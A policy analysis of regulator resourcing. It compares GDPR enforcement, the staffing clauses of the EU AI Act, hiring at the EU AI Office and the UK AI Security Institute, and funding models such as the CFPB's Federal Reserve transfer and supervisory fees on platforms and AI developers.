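### Money, procedure or leadership

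By May 2021, Ireland's data protection authority had issued four draft decisions in 164 cross-border cases, while Spain's had issued 41 from a smaller caseload. Spain's authority also had a smaller budget, €15.8 million compared with Ireland's €19 million, so the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) presented Ireland's record as a failure to act despite increased resources.

Spain's advantage over Ireland is less surprising given its technical staff. In 2020 it had 36 specialists to Ireland's 21, despite having less money. Comparing the two by budget also does not account for how hard their cases were, and few of Spain's would have involved companies as large as Google.

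The Irish and UK authorities both replied to critics that investigations of larger organizations take time. The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever* reported the Irish authority's reply but questioned it, pointing out that some Irish people were waiting more than a year for an answer to purely domestic complaints.

Later figures partly support the authority. By 2024, according to the Commission, it had imposed €2.8 billion in fines, two-thirds of the total for all EU authorities. It was also one of only five national authorities to close the median complaint within three months. ICCL's method may also have exaggerated the backlog because it treated every case without a draft decision as unresolved, although Ireland is among the countries that most often settle complaints by agreement.

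Cross-border procedure causes delays that more staff would not entirely remove. Other authorities can object to a lead authority's draft decision, and the EDPB settles the dispute if they cannot agree. It had done so nine times by late 2023, and each time it told the lead authority to change its draft. The Commission says each dispute takes significant resources and delays the outcome. Ireland has also taken the EDPB to court in three joined cases. National procedures also differ, and the Commission proposed common rules for cross-border cases in July 2023.

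Critics also blame the Irish authority's leadership. In July 2021 the Irish parliament's justice committee urged the authority to move from guidance to enforcement, and ICCL called for two additional commissioners. The Irish Times column argued that a regulator's choice of cases and the size of its fines depend only partly on its budget. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a regulator is reluctant to act or overloaded.

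Procedure and the difficulty of the cases seem to explain more of the delay than the size of the budget does. Ireland handled ordinary complaints quickly and its largest investigations slowly, as one would expect if the authority had enough general staff but too few lawyers and engineers who could take on a technology company. The Irish Times reported that the authority had offered a lead lawyer €60,000 to €70,000 to help regulate some of the world's richest companies. New money also takes years to produce experienced investigators, so the increases before 2021 may have contributed to the later fines. Leadership could still explain part of the delay, but these figures cannot show how much.

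### The same duty in the AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the EU AI Office in charge of supervising frontier models, so no single country can hold up that work. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including "high-risk" ones such as software that filters job applicants. Article 70(3) requires member states to give these authorities "adequate" technical, financial and human resources.

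This improves on the GDPR in three ways. The authorities must have enough staff "permanently available", which appears to rule out relying entirely on outside consultants. The article also lists the expertise that the staff must cover, starting with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing. Finally, states must review the authorities' needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether resources are adequate.

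But "adequate" is no easier to enforce than "necessary". The required expertise also includes data protection, fundamental rights and legal requirements, so an authority could satisfy much of it by hiring lawyers. The Act does not say how many people should understand AI or whether they must be able to test a system themselves. The state also assesses its own performance, and the Act does not require it to publish the result.

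The Act repeats another problem from the GDPR by giving authorities work that grows with demand. Each country must have at least one regulatory sandbox for supervised testing, originally by 2 August 2026. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that authorities must offer broad access and keep up with demand for places. Sandboxes need a lot of staff for the few companies they help. If many companies apply, an authority with a fixed number of engineers will have to take them away from supervising products already on sale.

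An authority may be named to do this work without having the capacity to do it. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, describe national authorities as having "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment depending on the country". This is their impression from work on AI assessment with industry partners rather than a count, and they are developing a tool that such authorities might use. Several interviewees likewise told FRA that data protection authorities were mostly unprepared to supervise AI.

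The Digital Omnibus amendments somewhat reduce the work of national authorities by moving oversight of some of the most technically demanding systems, such as AI in very large online platforms, to the EU AI Office, but they do not provide those authorities with engineers to oversee the remaining high-risk systems.

### Stronger clauses and their risks

A drafter who wants a stronger guarantee could set a minimum number of technical posts. Brave's figures imply that a minimum of ten specialists per country in 2020 would have required 22 of the 28 countries to add a total of 135 posts to the existing 305. This would have been a large increase in technical staff, but its cost would have been small relative to national budgets.

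A finance ministry may treat the minimum as a maximum and refuse to fund any specialists beyond it. An authority could also meet the minimum by relabelling other posts, such as that of a data ethics adviser, as technical. The statute should therefore define technical posts by the work people do and count only filled posts, because Germany's federal authority had almost twice as many specialist posts as specialists. Even with a strict definition, an authority might hire weak candidates to reach the minimum in time.

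A workload formula avoids fixing one number for years. The law could require, for instance, one specialist for a given number of cases. The result depends heavily on the ratio, as Ireland's 127 cases in 2020 show:

| Ratio | Specialists Ireland would have needed |
|---|---|
| Ireland's own (6.0 cases each) | 21 |
| The UK's (2.5 cases each) | 50 |
| Germany's (0.9 cases each) | 139 |

None of these ratios shows how many specialists a case requires, because each reflects what a government funded. A formula that ties staff to caseload also gives a regulator a reason to split cases or keep them open, and it would cut the staff of a regulator that cleared its backlog. Counting cases would be especially misleading for frontier AI, because a regulator might supervise only a few models, each needing months of work. Person-weeks of testing would be a better basis for the formula, provided someone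 outside the regulator checks the figures.

A law could require every authority to publish its filled technical posts, vacancies, departures and main skills each year, using a common definition. This would cost very little and would let legislators see a decline while it was happening. The most detailed counts of technical staff at Europe's authorities came from questionnaires sent out by a browser company and a civil liberties group, ICCL, and one Bavarian authority did not provide ICCL with data. Published figures would also show companies where the regulator is weak, so the most sensitive details, such as a team having only one expert on a subject, might go to a parliamentary committee in private. Publication has no effect if nobody in parliament acts on the figures.

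An independent review can strengthen a regulator's case for funding. FRA recommends objective reviews of authorities' workloads and describes one authority that at first resisted another independent body's criticism of how it handled complaints, but later used the assessment to support its request for a larger budget. A statute could require an auditor to compare the regulator's duties with its staff every two years, and require the government to publish its reasons if it rejects the auditor's recommendation.

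A regulator that asks for this clause should be ready to accept a reviewer's conclusion that it has enough money. A general auditor may not know how long a model evaluation takes and could rely on what senior managers say. The clause should therefore give the reviewer access to technical advice and to the staff who do the investigations. At two of the authorities that FRA visited, those staff disagreed with their managers about whether resources were sufficient.

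## Writing the hiring rules: the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

Even where the law requires adequate resources, personnel rules decide who may apply for a job, how long the contract lasts and how many months pass before a new employee starts. These rules can keep a post empty after the legislature has funded it. The UK launched AISI in 2023 and the European Commission launched the AI Office in 2024. Both have been recruiting from the same small group of people who can test advanced models, but under very different rules.

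### The July 2026 recruitment call

In July 2026, shortly before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office advertised for more enforcement staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings during 2027, all for contract agents, who are non-permanent employees of the EU institutions. The posts depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028–2034, neither of which had been settled, and the Commission may postpone or stop the recruitment.

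The call covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but does not divide the 40 posts among them. The technology specialist profile includes people who evaluate models, protect weights or try to break safeguards, but also project managers, compliance auditors and forecasters, many of whom could not run a test.

A related notice for a legal officer, the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), describes the later stages of hiring. Together, the two documents set out this sequence:

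1. The candidate fills in the AI Office's form by 8 September 2026 and registers separately with EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office.
2. When a post opens, the Office searches the forms for the best matches.
3. It may invite those candidates to EPSO's general multiple-choice test for contract staff, to an interview, or to both. Nobody can be hired without passing the test.
4. The chosen candidate supplies documents and has a medical check.
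5. The new employee starts in Brussels on a one-year contract, of which the first nine months are probation.

Someone who applied on the last day would wait almost four months for a post that opened on 1 January 2027, and almost sixteen months for one that opened at the end of that year. A good machine learning engineer is likely to receive other offers in that time. The Commission does not have to make an offer even to applicants it invites to the test.

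Applicants to the EU AI Office must be EU citizens, which rules out British and American researchers, even those who live in the EU. They also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, so an Irish engineer who speaks only English is not eligible. Under the legal officer notice, applicants must also have a university degree that an EU country recognizes.

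In the notice, the Commission encourages applications from 14 countries with too few nationals on its staff, including Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands. It also says it will choose on merit and reserve no posts for any nationality. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the pressure for national balance was probably an implicit political wish rather than a fixed rule. If so, legislators could not easily remove it by law.

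The Commission can renew the one-year contract, but only up to six years in total. All 40 staff are due to start in 2027, so those who stay the full six years will leave together in 2033. If the posts were filled evenly over time, this limit alone would force the Office to replace about seven people a year.

### What the AI Act could have changed

Most of these conditions come from the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants, the part of the EU staff rules that covers contract agents. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt those rules, just as they adopted the AI Act. But the EU treaties give staff rules their own legal basis, so lawmakers would probably have needed a companion law to change them.

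| Condition | Where it comes from | How it could have been different |
|---|---|---|
| EU citizenship | EU staff rules | The Commission may authorize exceptions; a companion law could have made a general one for evaluators |
| Second EU language | EU staff rules | A companion law |
| General selection test | The Commission's recruitment rules | The Commission could have used a technical exercise |
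| Six-year limit | EU staff rules for Commission departments | The AI Act could have created a separate agency |
| Salary grade | EU staff rules and a Commission decision on experience | A companion law with a special pay scale |
| Recruitment after the powers began | The Commission's plans and the budget | The AI Act could have set a date for filling key posts |

The negotiators of the AI Act could have created a separate agency instead of placing the AI Office inside a Commission department. According to the legal officer notice, EU agencies can sometimes give contract agents permanent contracts. The AI Office, as a directorate within a Commission department, can offer them only fixed terms. However, a separate agency would have taken longer to start because it would have needed its own management and premises, and its staff would still have needed EU citizenship.

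Lawmakers had a second chance in 2026, when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that members first proposed giving the Office enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies. The text Parliament adopted in June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, requires the Commission to give the Office adequate human, financial and technical resources. Parliament's summary mentions no minimum number of specialists and no change to the hiring rules. The new duty is therefore as hard to enforce as the GDPR's guarantee of "necessary" resources.

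### How many people work at the AI Office

Published staff counts for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they cover different groups. The table includes the Commission's figures, those already cited, and figures from four more sources: data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which cites the New York Times.

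| Date | Number | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole Office, about 30 of them on the AI Act | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Whole Office | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office | Transformer |
| Spring 2026 | More than 140 | Whole Office, over 40 of them in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Stan |
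| Late July 2026 | 71 | The safety unit and the compliance unit | Politis |
| End of July 2026 | 38 | Announced additions | ABC News |
| September 2026 | About 40 | Safety unit | Uuk |

The two enforcement units make up about half of the Office. If the safety unit had 36 people in July, the compliance unit had 35. The figure for the safety unit went from over 40 to 36 and back to about 40 within months, which could reflect departures, rounding or a different way of counting. These figures give no sign of noticeable growth in the unit between the spring and autumn of 2026, as its powers took effect.

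The whole Office grew by about 55 people between December 2024 and spring 2026, a net gain of roughly three a month. According to Transformer, it planned in autumn 2025 to recruit 35 more people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In spring 2026, the Commission said only that the total was more than 140. Either recruitment ran late or departures offset part of it.

The 38 additions come from the financial statement attached to the Digital Omnibus proposal, which the Council of the EU has published. The Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would take 53 full-time equivalents. It could move 15 from existing work and needed 38 more. It said it could not move more because current staff were fully occupied with the AI Act.

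The 38 posts are probably the "approximately 40" in the July call, although neither announcement mentions the other. If so, no one had started work in them when the enforcement powers began. The hiring would also be behind schedule, because the statement budgeted for six months of contract staff in 2026.

The statement also shows why the Commission might prefer contract agents. For 2027 it allows €4.86 million for 48 contract agents and seconded national experts (about €101,000 each) and €0.94 million for five permanent officials (€188,000 each). The first group is paid from Digital Europe, a programme that funds technology projects, so the Commission can add such staff without creating permanent posts. A legislature that wants longer contracts for evaluators should therefore expect to provide a different kind of post, and may have to provide nearly twice the money for each.

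### Pay, delays and vacant leadership posts

Recent job adverts for the Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. EU staff pay little tax, so their take-home pay compares well with academic salaries, but it is far below what AI companies offer. Under a general decision on contract agents, the Commission sets a recruit's starting grade by previous experience, so managers have little room to match other offers.

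Recruitment takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Funding more posts would not recover those candidates.

The Office's most visible trouble was in hiring leaders. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised it for having no head of AI safety or lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after its setup began. Both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025, at least nine months after applications for the adviser's job had closed. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its chief scientific adviser.

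It is harder to say what effect the vacancy had. The Commission missed its May 2025 deadline for the code of practice on general-purpose models while the adviser's post was empty, but an official told Euronews that the delay came from requests to extend the consultations. The missed deadline is therefore not good evidence that the Office lacked scientific leadership.

The Office attracted some strong candidates. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first employee, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organization RAND, and Simon Möller came from Google. At least two of the Office's staff left for AISI in 2025, but Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from AISI to the Office. These moves are too few to show which employer specialists prefer.

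In its reply to Parliament in spring 2026, the Commission presented the Office as technically prepared, citing the safety unit's technical staff, particularly in cybersecurity, and support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. This reasonably answers the charge that Brussels has only lawyers. But cybersecurity experts cannot judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the Commission did not say how many people could.

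### How the UK institute hired

AISI employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. By autumn 2026 it reported over 100 technical staff on its homepage, but no new total. The fairest comparison with the AI Office is when each body was about two years old. At that age, AISI had some 90 technical staff, while the Office had a little over 40 people in its safety unit, most of them technical.

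The British government's initial £100 million let AISI hire before it had a record of useful work and without waiting for Parliament to pass an AI law. AISI could also pay technical staff more than civil servants typically earn.

AISI tells applicants that many of its technical posts are open to people of almost any nationality, according to Transformer. This matters a good deal in London, where many AI researchers are foreign. Because AISI handles secret information, it will still have some posts it cannot open to everyone.

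AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a startup. AISI is still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A drafter should treat "like a startup" as a description of management and ask which rules the government waived, because only a specific exemption can be copied into a law.

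Within three months of its founding, AISI had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Ten people with five years each would reach that total, so it is better evidence of the quality of the hires than of their number. Several have held senior posts. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its long-time chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI.

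### Why AISI grew faster

Comparing the two bodies at the same age allows for AISI's head start of about a year. Money probably explains part of the remaining difference, since AISI started with more than double the AI Office's budget. But it can't explain why posts the AI Office had already advertised stayed empty for so long. The adviser's job, for example, had dozens of applicants. Slow selection and uncompetitive pay are better explanations for these vacancies, although a long search for the right candidate could look much the same from outside.

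London has more AI companies and researchers than Brussels. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that sought-after Europeans often went to the United States for higher pay or to European centres such as London, Paris and Amsterdam. The AI Office's call requires everyone to work in Brussels. The office could test whether location is the obstacle to hiring, without changing the citizenship rule, by opening a second site in Paris or Amsterdam, but this would split a small team.

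AISI also advertises its closeness to the prime minister. In a 2026 job advert, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, it promises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, and Leung also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. Political backing can move a stalled hiring request quickly, and it makes a job more attractive to someone who wants to influence policy. However, the evidence for this closeness is mostly AISI's own advertising, which does not show how often the prime minister acts on the institute's advice.

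Some researchers may prefer research to enforcement. Uuk pointed out that many AISI staff can concentrate entirely on advanced models because they are not part of a regulator. AISI staff can also publish their research, as they did with a study of AI persuasion in *Science*. The AI Office's technology specialists are also meant to build evaluations, but they will investigate infringements alongside lawyers and deal with companies and national authorities too.

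CAISI is a useful check on this explanation because it does similar work and also has no enforcement duties. Its predecessor hired the prominent researcher Paul Christiano early on, so research work has some appeal. Yet CAISI has remained small and has repeatedly lost its leaders. An agency without enforcement duties still needs money and steady political support to build a large team.

Britain had all these advantages at once, so nobody can separate their effects. The hiring rules are still the easiest to copy, because a legislature can open technical posts to foreigners and shorten the selection process. It can't give Brussels the advantages of London or guarantee a prime minister's interest.

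### What ministers can give, ministers can take away

Ministers can change AISI without legislation because no statute created it. In 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and the institute later described this as a shift to a clearer, more focused remit. Parliament did not have to vote on the change. An engineer who had joined to work on a subject outside the new remit would have had no legal guarantee that the work would continue.

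The leadership changed just as easily. During 2026 the AI Security Institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. In September the government made Leung vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By the end of November two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, were in charge, and they signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) together.

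So far this flexibility has mostly helped AISI. In October 2026 the finance minister announced an additional £120 million for it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), but a later minister could let the funding lapse without repealing a law. The AI Office's tasks are safer because they are in a regulation, which takes longer to change. The Digital Omnibus, for example, took about seven months to go from proposal to Parliament's vote. The AI Act gives the Office's staff much less protection, because their contracts depend on the next budget.

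A country can have both a secure body and quick hiring. AISI could hire quickly because the government relaxed the usual rules, and a statute can relax those rules too. A statute can also protect the body's existence and main tasks, which a minister's decision cannot do for long.

### Hiring provisions a drafter can write

Hiring delays add up when each step begins only after the previous one ends. Suppose advertising takes 4 weeks, a general test 6, interviews 4, medical and security checks 4, and the recruit's notice period at the old job 12. The post is then empty for 30 weeks. The provisions in the first three rows below would together reduce this to 16 weeks, 12 of which are the notice period, which the regulator does not control.

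| Provision | Effect on time from vacancy to start | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the regulator to advertise before a post falls vacant | Saves 4 weeks | Candidates lose interest if the money is late |
| Replace the general test with a technical exercise during interviews | Saves 6 weeks | A new body may have nobody qualified to mark it |
| Allow conditional offers while checks continue | Saves 4 weeks | A recruit may resign from a job and then fail a check |
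| Open technical posts to foreigners | Shortens the search but may lengthen security checks | Some tests involve information that foreigners may not see |
| Require a second language only where the job needs it | Shortens the search | Fewer staff can read documents from smaller countries |
| Offer permanent contracts or first terms of at least three years | Little effect on one vacancy, but fewer vacancies | Managers find it harder to replace weak recruits |
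| Require the head and chief scientist to be in post before powers begin | Sets a latest start date | The regulator may settle for a poor candidate |

Congress similarly exempted the SEC from competitive hiring procedures for accountants and some other professions, and vacancies fell within months. A drafter should limit such an exemption to technical posts and still require a public advert and a selection panel. Without these safeguards, a minister could use the exemption to hire allies.

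The first provision helps most where the regulator knows when a post will fall vacant. With fixed-term contracts it knows this years ahead, so an office with a six-year limit has no good reason to wait until an employee has left before starting a search. For a new regulator, the equivalent is for the legislature to provide recruitment money when it enacts the law. The EU AI Act entered into force two years before the enforcement powers began, which was enough time for even a slow hiring procedure.

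Deadlines for filling individual posts are easy to evade. If the law gives the regulator 90 days from the day it advertises a post, the regulator can meet the deadline by advertising late. The period should start on the day the post becomes vacant or funded. The regulator should also report the median wait for technical staff separately, because quick appointments of administrators could otherwise hide a year-long search for an evaluator.

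## Choosing how the regulator is funded

Faster hiring helps only while the regulator can pay the people it hires. An evaluator considering leaving a company for a regulator will want to know how secure the job is, which depends largely on who can cut the regulator's funding and how quickly.

Regulators get their money in four main ways. Many receive an annual appropriation. Others charge the firms they regulate a supervisory fee, which covers the cost of supervision. Some of these regulators keep the fees and set their own budgets, as the US supervisor of national banks does. In a third arrangement, used by the SEC, the regulator collects fees but can spend only what Congress votes each year. The fourth, a transfer from the central bank, is rare, and the main example is the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

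| Source | US example | Who can cut it, and how fast | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Congress, every year | A House majority and usually 60 of 100 senators |
| Fees that pass through the budget | SEC | Congress, every year | The same |
| Fees the regulator keeps | Supervisor of national banks | Its head, at the next fee notice; Congress, by changing the law | None for the head; usually 60 senators for a new law |
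| Central bank transfer | CFPB | Its director, within a quarter; Congress, by changing the law | None for the director; a simple majority if the change fits a budget bill |

When Congress cannot agree on a budget, it usually extends the previous year's funding. An agency on annual appropriations is therefore fairly safe from sudden abolition, but it may have to start new duties without an increase in funding. In a parliamentary system where the government controls a majority, one vote can usually cut any of the four funding sources, so they differ mainly in how quickly and visibly the cut happens.

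### The CFPB's formula and its ceiling

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act lets the CFPB's director decide how much money is "reasonably necessary" each year, and the Federal Reserve must transfer it, up to a cap. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the cap for 2013 was $597.6 million, which was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses of $4.98 billion, and that it then rose each year with an index of employment costs.

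Opponents argued in court that this arrangement bypassed Congress's constitutional control over spending. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in May 2024 by seven votes to two, holding that the funding was a valid appropriation even though Congress did not renew it each year. The ruling left Congress free to change the amount, which it did in July 2025.

Congress made the cut through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets certain tax and spending bills pass the Senate by a simple majority. The versions differed widely in what they would have left the bureau for fiscal 2025:

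| Version | Share of 2009 expenses | Index applied from | Cap for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | 12% | 2013 | $823 million |
| House bill, May 2025 | 5% | 2025 | $249 million |
| First Senate draft, June 2025 | 0% | – | $0 |
| Law of July 2025 | 6.5% | 2013 | $446 million |

The date from which the cap was indexed to inflation mattered almost as much as the percentage. If the House had kept its 5% but indexed the cap from 2013, the cap would have been about $343 million. So about $94 million of the $197 million difference between the House bill and the final law came from an inflation clause that few people outside the negotiations would have noticed.

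The zero cap failed because the Senate's parliamentarian advised that it broke the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of reconciliation bills. But the procedure also worked against the bureau's supporters, whose amendment to keep the old cap needed three-fifths of the Senate to overcome a budget objection, while the bill containing the cut needed only a majority.

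The bureau was an easy target for budget savings because its money came from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve normally pays its surplus to the Treasury, so a smaller transfer to the bureau eventually means more public revenue. Congress had told the banking committees to find at least $1 billion in savings over ten years, and official forecasters expected the lower cap to save about $2 billion. A similar cut to a fee-funded regulator would save the Treasury little, because the regulator's income would fall along with its spending.

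The CFPB's director could cut the bureau's funding without any vote. In 2018 an acting director skipped one quarterly funding request and spent reserves instead. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the new acting director, announced that he would request no more money that year. The bureau's reserve fell from about $350 million in April to $115 million in September. The administration then argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw money while the Federal Reserve was running at a loss. A federal court ordered the bureau to make a request, and in 2026 it asked for $145 million for one quarter and $75.8 million for the next. In September 2026 another judge ruled that the attempt to halt the funding had been unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

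Dodd-Frank funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through a transfer from the Federal Reserve, so the bureau does not depend on annual appropriations from a Congress that may be hostile to it. The act caps the transfer but sets no minimum, so a director hostile to the bureau can still starve it of money by requesting very little.

### What happened to the staff

In February 2025 the bureau's leaders ordered employees to stop work and dismissed 182 people who were on probation or fixed-term appointments. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a report by the inspector general for the Federal Reserve and the bureau, found that employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave in one two-week period, equivalent to about 1,447 people on full-time paid leave. In March, courts reinstated the dismissed employees. In April the bureau sent layoff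 notices to more than 1,400 people, about 87% of its workforce, and a judge suspended the notices the next day.

No mass layoff had taken effect by July 2026, but the bureau had already shrunk by a third, from 1,758 employees in fiscal 2024 to 1,174 in March 2026. Court orders can stop dismissals but cannot prevent employees from leaving. In NOTUS's *Diminished But Still Alive*, employees describe being ordered to move across the country for jobs that their leaders had repeatedly tried to eliminate, and an information technology worker says that hardly anyone was being asked to do their job.

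The bureau's technologists, recruited to work on subjects such as chatbots in consumer finance, had been among the first staff dismissed. They were on fixed-term appointments of one to four years, according to American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB*. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, counted more than 20 technologists dismissed. Erie Meyer, who had resigned as chief technologist days earlier, said the bureau had dismissed all or nearly all of them, as reported in Context's *Technologists among scores fired at consumer watchdog*. The March court order also covered fixed-term staff, but it is unclear how many technologists returned or stayed. A regulator that hires its specialists on short contracts, as the EU AI Office does, makes them easier to remove than its lawyers.

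In March 2026 the bureau's deputy director proposed keeping 556 people. His memorandum, *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (Gradler, 2026), states that complying with the lower cap, by then $466.8 million, would be "mathematically impossible" without reducing the workforce. But his figures support only a much smaller reduction. Without the plan, he expected the bureau to need $268.6 million for the second half of the year, or about $537 million over a full year, which is about $70 million above the cap. With the plan, it would need $181.1 million for the half-year, or about $362 million over a full year, which is more than $100 million below the cap. The bureau's leadership therefore chose to cut more than the cap required, and the memorandum also cites their "discretionary priorities".

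The proposed cuts would hit inspection much harder than technical support. The office that runs the bureau's computers, software and cybersecurity would keep 75 of its 127 staff, while the division that examines companies would keep 77 of 350. The technology office's share of the workforce would rise from 11% to 13%.

In July 2026, a court paused the dispute over the plan until two days after the Senate confirms a director, or until 4 January 2027 if it has not confirmed one by then. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* that Vought's term ended on 1 August and that Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, replaced him as acting director. Williams (2026) reports in *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking* that a Senate committee approved the nominee, Brian Johnson, on a party-line vote in September.

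### The case for annual control

Critics of the CFPB's funding make a serious argument that it weakens democratic control. An annual budget lets elected representatives review an agency regularly, and forbid a particular rule or shift money between tasks without rewriting the founding law. The bureau's money would otherwise go to the Treasury, so taxpayers bear the cost as they would if Congress had voted the funds. Congress can still hold hearings, order audits and refuse to confirm a director, but it cannot make the bureau justify next year's spending before the bureau receives the money.

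Vought made the argument to Congress in July 2026, calling the bureau "structurally defective" and asking Congress to fund it through annual appropriations. Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026) also reports that the Republican chairman of the House committee warned that a future director could reverse course "with the stroke of a pen". Democrats objected to the cuts in staff and funding. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee had already backed a bill to restore the bureau's funding and lock it in (Berry, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*, 2026).

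The bureau's history supports part of the critics' case. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bureau's budget may have swung so widely because one director controlled most of it. Those swings hurt an agency that depends on specialists, whichever party causes them. But annual appropriations might not have prevented them, since a president who wants a smaller agency can also request less from Congress. Legislators could address both concerns with a multi-year budget that has a minimum and a maximum, and a multi-member board that must approve any request below the minimum.

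### When duties grow and posts do not

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises US futures and swaps markets, depends on annual appropriations. It had about 700 employees in 2024 and lost many of them in 2025, when the administration was shrinking the federal workforce. In July 2025 the House passed the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, by 294 votes to 134. The House version would expand the CFTC's job by putting it in charge of registering and supervising exchanges, brokers and dealers that trade "digital commodities". The agency's role in the ordinary cash markets for these assets had mostly been limited to pursuing fraud and manipulation after the fact.

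An agency can choose which fraud cases to pursue, but it has to answer every exchange that applies for registration and then supervise those it registers. Suppose the CFTC has 700 staff and this work takes 70 of them. If Congress extends the old budget, the agency has to move those 70 people from futures and swaps. It may also lack the right people to move, since an expert in grain futures may not be able to judge how an exchange protects the digital keys to its customers' assets.

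An AI regulator would face the same problem if lawmakers added AI agents or companion chatbots to its mandate. The safest clause delays each new duty until the regulator has the money and a stated number of posts to carry it out. Opponents could then block the duty by refusing the money, but the refusal would at least be visible. Lawmakers could instead fund the new duty with fees from the newly regulated industry.

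### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU already charges technology companies for supervision under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Article 43 lets the European Commission recover its estimated supervision costs each year from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The fees for the first year were about €45 million. By 2025 the Commission had more than 100 people working on enforcement. The law reserves the fee income for supervision and enforcement, so it does not compete with other items in the EU budget. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no equivalent fee for the AI Office.

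The Commission divides the cost among the platforms mainly by their number of users. Each company's fee is capped at 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year, and the other companies cover any amount above the cap. For example, if supervision costs €9 million and three platforms have equal numbers of users, each platform's share is €3 million. If one of them made a loss, its cap is zero and the other two pay €4.5 million each, provided that each had a net income of at least €9 billion.

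Meta and TikTok challenged the first fees they were charged. Meta complained that some companies with many users paid nothing because they had reported losses. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the two companies' fees, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions instead of in a general legal act. The court kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct this. The ruling did not reject the idea of charging a fee, and the law's drafters could have avoided the problem by putting the counting method in the law.

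### A fee on five AI developers

The platform formula would suit frontier AI poorly. A model can be dangerous when it has few users, or before its release, when only the developer's employees can use it. The ceiling of 0.05% of net income is a bigger problem, because raising $84 million under it would require combined profits of $168 billion. A developer inside a very profitable technology group might pay nearly all of the fees, while an independent developer with a more capable model could report a loss and pay nothing.

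Revenue is a better basis. The table divides $84 million a year, the Institute for Progress' estimate of what a fully equipped CAISI would cost, among five hypothetical developers with combined revenue of $100 billion.

| Developer | Revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | By revenue after A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $16.8 million | $33.6 million | – |
| B | $30 billion | $16.8 million | $25.2 million | $42.0 million |
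| C | $20 billion | $16.8 million | $16.8 million | $28.0 million |
| D | $8 billion | $16.8 million | $6.7 million | $11.2 million |
| E | $2 billion | $16.8 million | $1.7 million | $2.8 million |

Equal shares are simple and hard to dispute, but they cost E 0.84% of its revenue and A only 0.04%. They would also discourage new competitors. Shares proportional to revenue cost every developer 0.084%, but the regulator then depends heavily on A.

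If A leaves the market and the regulator cannot recalculate the bills until the next year, it loses $33.6 million, enough to fund about 74 of its 184 posts at the institute's rates. Under equal shares it would lose $16.8 million, or 37 posts. Its workload would shrink by much less than its income, because part of the work does not depend on the number of models. Once the regulator recalculates, B's bill rises by two-thirds even though B has changed nothing.

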